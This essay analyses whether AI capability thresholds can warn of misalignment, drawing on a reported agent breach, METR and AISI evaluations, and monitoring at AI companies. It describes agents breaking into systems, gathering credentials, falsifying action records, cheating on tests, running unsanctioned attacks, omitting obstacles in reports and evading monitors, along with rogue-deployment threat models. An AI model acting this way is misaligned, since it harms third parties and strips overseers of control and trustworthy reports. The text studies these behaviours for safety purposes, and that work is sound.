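Paul Christiano thinks the breach was close to something much worse. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave his views on his own behalf. 80,000 Hours summarises one of his lectures from November as arguing that the breach followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

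Much of the evidence fits the comparison. The agents gained unauthorized access, recruited others, divided up the work and collected credentials that might be useful later. Some stopped working on their own tasks and did whatever would help the group. The agents also tampered with records of their actions. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false records that agents had created deliberately, although the false records the investigators saw were small and easy to notice.

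Christiano attributes this behaviour to current training, which he says produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He therefore expects the danger to grow as models become more capable, and puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He describes such figures as subjective opinion, since there are no comparable past events to calculate them from.

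An essay in Breakthrough Journal argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, and that their experience is in separating real risks from exaggerated ones in environmental debates. In their account, training rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and the agents applied the same habits when OpenAI gave them impossible tasks, enormous computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something fails. They add that no high-profile incident has involved a commercially released model operating under reasonable safeguards.

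The sceptics are right about most of the causes. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the environment's limits became more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and that the training reinforced them. It also found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. A multistate letter to OpenAI, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General (2026), agrees that security was poor and accuses the company of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. OpenAI replies that it had tested the environment and that the agents exploited flaws nobody knew about.

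However, learned shortcuts can still be misalignment. A habit of breaking into other people's computers to improve a score is dangerous whether or not the model has a deeper motive. The statement about released models also needs qualifying. Sol was commercially available and took part, so whether the incident counts as one involving a released model depends on how one treats OpenAI's removal of safeguards. The agents also first misused OpenAI's systems during training in May, before OpenAI's tests of how well its models could hack.

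There is also evidence against treating the breach as a near miss. The investigators found that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. In one of the worst exceptions, an agent proposed a harmful code change under a misleading description, as a disloyal employee might. Some agents refused to join the attack because they recognised it as unethical, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. An agent hoping to take over would also have had little reason to risk discovery for a test score.

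The two sides mostly disagree about what a more capable model would do after similar training. Christiano expects the missing ambition to appear, while the sceptics expect better training and security to fix the problem. One breach can't settle which side is right. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether agents would have been willing to do worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Both of the things Christiano found missing are propensities, which is a problem for thresholds because a model that had them could get the same scores as one that lacked them on every test of hacking, autonomy or AI research.

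### The incidents that nobody noticed

We know about these cases because somebody noticed them, so misbehaviour that is easy to notice looks more common than other kinds. The July agents caused an outage, attacked a company with its own security team, and set off an alarm. Hugging Face would have had reason to investigate even if OpenAI had noticed nothing. If a model slightly skewed the results of a safety experiment, there might be no outage and no outside victim to complain. The known incidents are therefore better evidence about conspicuous break-ins than about the quiet sabotage that could do lasting damage.

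They also can't show how often models misbehave, because nobody knows how many comparable tests passed without trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a more useful figure because it also counted the uneventful runs. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one. A rate from so few runs is imprecise, and it describes the institute's tests, not ordinary use. But developers could publish the same figure for each new model, and a rising rate would be a warning whether or not the model had crossed a capability threshold.

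## Does success on assigned tasks show whether a model will pursue goals of its own?

Almost every test of autonomy starts with a person giving the model a goal, so a model with its own goal of taking over could earn the same scores as one without it. Thresholds based on these tests can signal misalignment only if models that do well at assigned work are also more likely to do harmful things that nobody assigned.

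### What the tester supplies

To test autonomy, a tester chooses a task whose outcome is easy to check, such as writing a program that must pass a set of hidden tests. The tester connects the model to a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The model attempts the task several times. To find out the most the model can do, the tester may also turn off its safeguards, reword its instructions or improve the scaffold. Google adds scaffolding to test the kind of system people are likely to build with the model. These choices can change the result. When METR moved its tests to new software, two of the five models it compared did significantly worse than they had with the old software.

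Some of these tests are now very demanding. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models a single objective on a simulated company network and left them to plan, experiment and recover from failure without help. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached the objective in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

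However, AISI still chose the objective. A misaligned model acting on its own would have to supply several things that a tester normally provides:

| What the model would have to do | What happens in an assigned test |
|---|---|
| Form an aim | The tester states it |
| Keep the aim across sessions | The model usually works in one run, with the aim in its instructions |
| Plan | The model does this itself |
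| Notice a chance to act | The tester provides one and tells the model to use it |
| Judge whether acting is too risky | Failure usually costs the model nothing |

Assigned tasks thoroughly test only planning. To pursue goals of its own, a model must also have an aim, keep it across sessions and find chances to act, but these requirements may be easier to meet than they look. A model doesn't need to invent an aim if training has given it a bad habit, and it doesn't need to remember the aim if every copy starts each session with the same habit. It would still lose the details of a plan between sessions, which would hinder a scheme lasting months but not a harmful act that takes an afternoon. A model that works on a company's code all day will also come across many chances to act.

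Elicited capability is therefore best understood as a rough ceiling on what a model could do in pursuit of its own goals, provided the testers got its best work. It doesn't show how much of that ability, if any, the model would use.

### Errors in both directions

A model can do long, difficult tasks without showing any long-term aims. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year. Agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. When tasks were hard, the agents routinely deceived people or went beyond their instructions to finish or appear to finish. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

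These models would have counted as dangerous under a task-length threshold of several days. That might have been sensible, given how often they deceived people, but METR would not have found the deception by measuring task length. METR also relied partly on incidents the companies had reported to it, so an aim that a model hid well might not have appeared in the evidence.

A model with modest scores can also do harm that nobody asked for. Sol failed every run on AISI's simulated network, yet copies of it took part in the July breach. One reason is that a tester chooses a target of fixed difficulty, while a model acting without instructions can take the easiest opportunity. Sol's failure is good evidence that it couldn't break into a well-protected network in the time allowed, but weak evidence about what it would do in a badly protected one.

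METR tried to avoid both errors by assessing capability, alignment and monitoring separately, then combining the results. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. A lasting rogue deployment would depend most on strategy, stealth and anticipating opponents, and the agents were much weaker at these than at engineering.

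### Replication, one step at a time

AISI has also tested autonomous replication by dividing it into component tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. Success on these tasks rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, would have applied ASL-3 to a model that succeeded at half of Anthropic's own basic survival tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but a score above 60% would have been cause for concern by that standard.

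Success on individual steps doesn't show that a model could complete the whole task. If replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. A second attempt at each step would raise this to about 42%, so its chance of success depends heavily on whether a failed step alerts anyone. Tests of separate steps also leave out the long period afterwards, when a model would have to keep paying for its computers while people tried to shut it down.

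The tests also leave out motive, because AISI's testers asked the models to do each step. A score of 60% is therefore relevant both to the danger of a person telling a model to spread and to the danger of a model deciding to do so itself. Only the person's intentions matter in the first case, and the score doesn't show how likely the second is.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of autonomy. To calculate it, METR times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time a human expert takes on a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. It suggests that agents struggle more with stringing many steps together than with the individual steps.

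METR therefore fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with an 8-hour horizon and a b of 1 would succeed at 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. An 8-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 8 hours, or that anyone could rely on it to finish a day's work.

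The estimates are least certain for long tasks, which matter most for thresholds. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that would take a person at least 8 hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The new set gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from just under 3 hours to about 12. The estimate for the same GPT-5 model was 55% higher on the new set than on the old one.

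The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if those estimates were wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, a model's horizon could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

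An error of that size is a problem because a threshold has to be set at a particular level. A model measured at 8 hours might really be at 3.5 or 18. If horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error equals about five months of progress, which a developer would have to add to the safety buffer it already needs.

Time horizons have still been useful for ruling out danger. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and cited it as part of the argument that the model posed little risk of automating AI research or replicating on its own. This inability argument was strong because even the top of METR's range was under 6 hours. It requires a horizon that is both low and measurable, and within a few models the horizons were neither.

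### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure Sol's horizon and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using a disallowed strategy as cheating. For example, Sol sometimes obtained information about hidden tests instead of solving the problem.

Testers can treat such attempts in three ways. Imagine that a model attempts a task ten times, succeeds honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the testers throw out the runs in which it cheated. For Sol, the choice made an enormous difference:

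| How METR treated cheating | Sol's 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest of the three figures puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR did not regard any of the three as robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR instead relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond its rivals, could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement.

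METR usually counts cheating runs as failures. This makes sense for measuring honest work, since a customer who wants a working program gains nothing from a fake one, but it works badly for a threshold meant to warn of misalignment. A model that often cheats gets a lower time horizon than an equally able model that follows the rules, so the worse-behaved model appears further from the threshold. The cheating runs also show relevant abilities, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is closer to what a misaligned model would do than writing the program is.

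METR's testers chose the goal and the rules, and Sol broke the rules without being told to. This cheating is direct evidence about unassigned behaviour, but not evidence that Sol had goals of its own, because the model was still trying to complete, or appear to complete, its assigned task. Most of the misbehaviour in the July breach was of the same kind. METR also warned that the wording of instructions affects how often a model cheats, so part of the cheating rate may be due to the test rather than the model.

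METR found it partly reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch and report it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. This seems right, but it makes the evidence hard to interpret. A falling rate of misbehaviour could mean that training has worked or that monitoring has stopped working, and testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell which.

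### What newer estimates add

METR's next large update came in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from clearly below it a year earlier.

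Work inside AI companies shows a larger gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, 41 and 33 times shorter than those extrapolated from METR's tests. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the difference comes from whose time is counted, since an expert who knows a project may need only a tenth of the time that METR's testers would.

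Naam's figures suggest that a task-length threshold might be met well before a model could run a long operation in a real company. But they don't show that such a model would be harmless, because a model looking for a way to do damage needs only one of its many tasks to offer a good opportunity, whereas a researcher needs it to succeed at a particular task.

Success on assigned tasks does not measure a model's inclination to pursue goals of its own. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it looked at whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment. Testers often assess capability separately from alignment, which is a problem only if someone later treats the capability result as a measure of both.

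### Testing what models do unasked

AISI has tried to directly measure models' inclination to act outside their assigned tasks. In the tests described in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published in September, it asked models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and watched whether they attacked anything else. Another AI system simulated the whole environment, so the models could not harm anyone. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, to see what the models would attempt.

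Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

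These numbers combine inclination and ability, because a model has to both attempt an attack and finish it. Suppose Sol and Astra both tried in 30% of runs, but Sol finished 21% of its attempts and Astra finished 97%. They would then complete attacks in about 6% and 29% of runs, with no difference in inclination. AISI found that Astra took more unsanctioned actions of several kinds, including deceiving simulated developers, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Publishing attempts and completions separately would help show how much it does explain.

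AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse than usual because it thinks nothing is at stake, or better because it thinks someone is grading it. METR gave little weight to such tests in its own study of the companies and preferred incidents from real use. However, AISI based its scenarios on real incidents, and models had already done similar things outside a simulation.

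OpenAI, by contrast, reports from its own evaluations that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be true, since a model might follow most restrictions better but do worse in one tempting situation. A threshold based on the average would then miss the behaviour that could do the most damage.

### Google's instrumental reasoning levels

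In September 2025, Google tried to set a threshold that better reflects whether a model will pursue goals of its own. It based its misalignment levels on instrumental reasoning, which is working out what steps would help achieve a goal. The levels concern situational awareness and stealth, two abilities that such reasoning could give a model.

A model reaches Level 1 when it has enough of both that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. Google suggested responding with an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning during high-stakes internal work. A model reaches Level 2 when Google cannot rule this out even while monitoring what the model writes. Google suggested no safeguard for Level 2 and described finding one as a subject of active research.

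These levels cover more of the table at the start of this section than a time horizon does. Situational awareness helps a model notice a chance to act, and judging the risk requires some sense of who is watching. But they are still levels of ability, and a loyal model could reach both, just as a good security officer knows how someone could get past the guards. Reaching Google's levels would indicate that a model could pursue its own aims without detection, but not that it had any.

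Unlike Google's other levels, its misalignment levels had no acceptance criteria, which would state what makes the risk acceptable once a model reaches a level. Google described the misalignment levels as "exploratory and intended for illustration only", left misalignment off its list of formal risk domains, and recommended no security level for it.

The definitions suggest that an acceptance criterion for Level 2 would be hard to write. The criterion would have to state how a developer could show that its safeguards were good enough, but at Level 2 the main safeguard, monitoring, has failed. Whether a model has reached Level 2 also depends on the quality of the monitor, so a developer could move a model into Level 2 by weakening its monitoring, or back below it by improving the monitoring. Google has since replaced these levels with a stealth and situational awareness level that does require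 regular assessments.

Recent OpenAI models show why the distinction between ability and inclination still matters. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors in some tests, but mostly when testers had instructed them to. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. By Google's definitions, such models seem to be approaching Level 2. But tests that instruct models to hide things can't show whether they would do so without being told to.

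### Does unassigned harm rise with time horizon?

The most useful evidence would be a comparison, across many models, of time horizon and how often each model takes harmful actions that nobody assigned. If the two rise together closely, a time-horizon threshold would be a reasonable substitute for a direct measure of misalignment. If there is little relationship, developers need a separate trigger based on behaviour. If well-trained models become both more capable and better behaved, strict autonomy thresholds would produce more false alarms over time.

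The evidence is thin and mixed. AISI's rates of 0%, 6.3% and 29.2% rise with newer models, but they cover one kind of behaviour in three models from a single company. OpenAI's finding that Astra breaks fewer restrictions than Sol points in the opposite direction. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High level for self-improvement, yet thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Thezvi suspects that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since the tests become less trustworthy as models get better at recognising them.

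A good study would therefore need to give every model the same scenarios and safeguards, and include models from several companies, since one company's training methods could produce a trend by themselves. It would also need to measure ability without penalising cheating, because METR's usual rule lowers the time horizons of the models that cheat most, which could hide a real relationship between capability and misbehaviour.

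Test recognition could also hide an increase in misbehaviour. Suppose a weaker model would misbehave in 5% of real situations and recognises 10% of tests, while a stronger model would misbehave in 10% and recognises 60%. If both behave perfectly when they recognise a test and otherwise behave as usual, researchers will see misbehaviour in 4.5% of the weaker model's tests and 4% of the stronger model's, so the more dangerous model would look slightly safer. Developers already have records of ordinary work, which avoid much of this problem. For each model, they could publish how many harmful unassigned actions their monitors found per thousand tasks of a given length, and an estimate of how many the monitors miss.

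## Do access, permissions and the number of copies matter more than capability?

How much harm a model will do depends on how many tasks it does and what it can reach while doing them, as well as on its rate of harmful actions per task. If a model attempts something seriously harmful once in every ten million tasks, a small firm that uses it to draft letters will probably never see an attempt, but a company that gives it a hundred million tasks a year on its own training software should expect about ten a year.

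### A formula for expected harm

The number of serious harmful acts to expect in a year is roughly:

tasks run × share of tasks with sensitive access × chance of an attempt per sensitive task × chance that it succeeds × chance that nobody notices in time

Sensitive access would let a model do serious damage, such as permission to change training code or safety test results. In April, Anthropic set a high bar for what counts as a serious act, giving the example of one that makes a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely.

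Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents that each do 10 tasks a day, or about 110 million tasks a year. Suppose also that the model makes one attempt per ten million sensitive tasks, that 10% of attempts succeed, and that 30% of the successful ones go unnoticed. The table shows what happens when the company or the model changes.

| Deployment | Attempts | Successful and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 agents, all tasks sensitive | 11 a year | One in 3 years |
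| 300 agents, all tasks sensitive | One in 9 years | One in 300 years |
| 30,000 agents, 2% of tasks sensitive | One in 5 years | One in 150 years |
| 30,000 agents, all tasks sensitive, abler model (50% succeed, 60% of those unnoticed) | 11 a year | 3 a year |

Only the last two factors in the formula depend directly on capability. The company decides how many agents to run and what they can reach, and the chance of an attempt depends mostly on training.

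The two capability factors are also probabilities, so neither can exceed 100%. In the example, even a perfect saboteur would be only 33 times as dangerous as the original model. Going from 300 agents to 30,000 makes the danger 100 times greater, and the company could then run 300,000. But if a model cannot do the damage at all, its chance of success is zero and the number of copies makes no difference.

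Capability could still matter more than access, permissions and the number of copies if it helps a model conceal what it does. If good monitoring misses only one successful act in ten thousand, a model that learned to evade it could become thousands of times more dangerous without the company running any more copies.

### How many agents, and what they can reach

The figure of 30,000 agents comes from Anthropic. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that about that many were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 1,000 per agent per day.

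Anthropic screens every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in a month. If serious attempts were as rare as in the example, those blocked decisions would include fewer than one a month. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that another system, which checks transcripts after the agent has acted, flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. People read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000, so a serious attempt reaches them only if the automated review ranks it near the top.

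Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and human review now limits how fast the company can work.

Help Net Security's *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (2026) describes a two-week sprint in August in which Claude found bottlenecks in Anthropic's products and wrote the fixes, with more than 150 threads running at one point. Engineers set the goals and approved all of the 3,000 or more changes. Ten minutes on each would have taken 500 hours, or the full working time of about six people over the two weeks. The team put risky changes behind switches, tried the riskiest on employees first, and said that no change caused an incident for customers. These precautions are sensible against ordinary bugs, but they would not catch a flaw designed to stay dormant.

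The share of the work that involves sensitive access is harder to find out. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing power behind Anthropic's AI-driven research went to safety work, where several of the sabotage pathways Anthropic has identified begin. If 12% of tasks were sensitive, the 30,000 agents in the example would make about 1.3 attempts a year. But the true share could be much higher, because training code and security systems are sensitive too, and a share of computing power may differ from a share of tasks.

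Anthropic's statements about permissions suggest that its controls on its own agents are still incomplete. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents, so some of those uses presumably lacked it before. Anthropic was also building controls to stop employees accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Among the topics of the August risk report, thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

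Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies. Access is also hard to judge from outside. Anyone can test a released model, but only its developer knows how many copies it runs internally and which systems they can change.

### Copies of one model fail together

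The formula gives an average, which can mislead when all the workers are copies of one model, because copies share the same weights and therefore the same flaws. Human employees differ, so one engineer's disloyalty is little evidence that another is disloyal.

Two hypothetical models each average one attempt in ten million tasks, all of them sensitive. Model A's copies fail independently. Model B has a 99% chance of being entirely safe and a 1% chance of a shared flaw that produces one attempt in every 100,000 tasks.

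| Agents | Average attempts a year, either model | Chance of any attempt, Model A | Chance of any attempt, Model B | Attempts if Model B has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 11 | Nearly 100% | 1% | About 1,100 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 10% | 1% | 11 |

Running fewer copies of Model A makes an attempt much less likely. If Model B has the flaw, running fewer copies only reduces the number of attempts, so using 300 copies instead of 30,000 gives a company little protection against a single irreversible act.

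Running many copies of a model also makes a shared flaw easier to discover. At 30,000 agents, a flawed Model B would make about three attempts a day, and monitoring that caught 1% of them would find about 11 in a year. But this evidence only accumulates after a company starts using a model, so a company that moves all its agents to a new model at once has no such record for almost its entire AI workforce.

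Monitors can share the flaw too. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an automated filter had selected from a wider search. If the reviewing model has the same blind spot as the model under review, the chance of an attempt and the chance of missing it rise together, so multiplying their averages underestimates the chance of an undetected attempt.

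A rate of one attempt in ten million tasks may mean that the model misbehaves reliably in an unusual situation that comes up that often, rather than at random. Anthropic wrote in April that the main risk from accidental tendencies of this kind comes when the situation also happens to offer a good opportunity to do damage, a combination it expected to be "rare, but possible". If the situation occurs only in sensitive work, cutting the model's access during other tasks would not prevent any attempts.

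### Copies can work together

When copies cooperate, their chance of success depends on how many there are. Suppose an attack requires an unknown flaw in a computer system, and each agent has a 1% chance of finding one. A single agent will probably fail. If 300 agents search independently and share what they find, there is a 95% chance that at least one finds a flaw, which all of them can then use.

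Companies are now building teams of this size. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that used a shared database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check line by line. People chose that goal and built the database, and the project had several layers of safety controls. In the July breach, agents organised themselves without such help. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports a Reuters finding that OpenAI's agents also left messages for each other on ten other websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site.

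Agents that share weights don't necessarily share an aim. In one of Anthropic's experiments, several Claude agents worked in the same space and competed for resources and good evaluations. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* reports that Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent. The researchers had set up the rivalry, so the result doesn't show how agents would treat each other in ordinary work. It suggests that a developer can't assume either cooperation or conflict, and has to test groups of agents in conditions like those they will work in.

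### METR's study of four companies

METR's study of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is the most thorough outside look at how AI companies use their own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes it as a pilot covering 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its models, including their raw written reasoning, and private information about their capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, let the companies decide which private details it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

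METR assessed each company rather than a particular model. Developers usually commission an assessment when they release a model, so the assessment misses models kept for internal use and any access granted later. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically and tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

It sorted its evidence on capability, alignment and monitoring into means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might.

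To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which it says ranged from hacking its own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. In a benchmark called MirrorCode, agents had to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, and they finished some that would take people weeks.

In assessing motive, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR also considered what the companies' training rewarded. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes a case in which an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to remove the evidence.

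On opportunity, METR found that the best models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors that read the reasoning were likely to work. The companies told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Their monitors varied in quality but had caught many cases of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors found weaknesses, although METR judged that current models would have great difficulty exploiting them.

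METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not make it hard to shut down. This is evidence against the view that access always matters more than capability, because the agents had enough access to begin but lacked the strategic skill and stealth to keep going against a company determined to stop them. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months.

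METR had more independence in the pilot than in its earlier arrangements because the companies had no right to approve the public report. But they could withdraw silently at any time before approving the release of their information. They could also redact or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not think important, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons is understandable, but one would have been especially useful here. If two companies had similarly capable models and one restricted or monitored its models much better, readers could have seen how much those precautions changed the risk.

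### Does capability stand in for access?

Someone who accepts the formula can still defend capability thresholds. They can argue that companies give their best models the most important work and the least supervision, so a model that is not very capable will not have dangerous access, and a capability threshold will catch dangerous access too. Anthropic made this connection in April, when it wrote that models roughly as capable as its research scientists would probably do significant technical work with very little human oversight. It also described Mythos Preview as both much more capable than any earlier model and more autonomous in use.

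The broad trend supports this reply. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, and Anthropic introduced several stronger models in between. But access has often changed when capability had changed little or not at all.

A model's access can grow after its developer has finished testing it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its own staff first and then to a small group of customers. The wider release would have increased the number of tasks and the variety of systems the model could reach without changing its score on any capability test.

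The number of copies can also grow faster than capability. In September, Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem written by dozens of agents using a model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. Two months later, Martin describes the team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2. The team had grown at least tenfold while the model had advanced by about one minor version. The newer model may have been better at teamwork, so capability could explain part of the growth, but a threshold based on one agent's performance would capture very little of that growth.

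Outside the company, a more capable model can be less widely available. Customers have no access to Model 2, although the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes it as slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. This only slightly weakens the reply, because Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from customers' use unlikely compared with harm from its own use.

Models of very different capability can get access by accident. In all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the models had internet access only because of a misconfigured test. These models ranged from an early Opus 4.6 to the much stronger Mythos 5, and nobody had decided to trust any of them with access to real systems.

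Anthropic's searches give a rough idea of how much that access mattered. The first search, of about 141,000 hacking tests, found three incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found only one more. Incidents were therefore thousands of times as common in the first group. This comparison exaggerates the effect of access, because the first group consisted entirely of hacking tests, run with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. But no capability threshold would have separated the two groups, because many of the same models were presumably in both.

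A developer can also fail to notice that its models have crossed a threshold while it expands their access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A few weeks after 15 July, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at once. If the models had crossed the threshold, the company expanded its agents' work to that scale without the warning that was supposed to come first.

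## Does faster AI research measure how much time is left to fix alignment?

The early warning threshold that METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed in July concerns how fast AI is improving. Faster progress leaves people less time to find and repair a misaligned model before its successors become dangerous. But pace is only one of three things that determine how much time they have:

time to spare = (distance to danger ÷ pace of progress) − time the repair takes

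Measuring the pace of AI research does not show how much more capable models must become before a misaligned one could do serious damage, or how long it will take to fix alignment. If models can already do such damage, there is no time to spare, however fast or slow research is.

### What counts as reaching the threshold

The table gives the current definitions. Some concern what a model can do, and others how fast AI is improving.

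| Company and level | Ability | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated research | Models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost | Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |
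| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google, acceleration level 1 | None | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| Google, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | None |

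When an Anthropic or OpenAI threshold lists both an ability and a pace, meeting either one is enough to cross it. OpenAI calls the superhuman agent a leading indicator, because it should appear before the acceleration, and the fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator.

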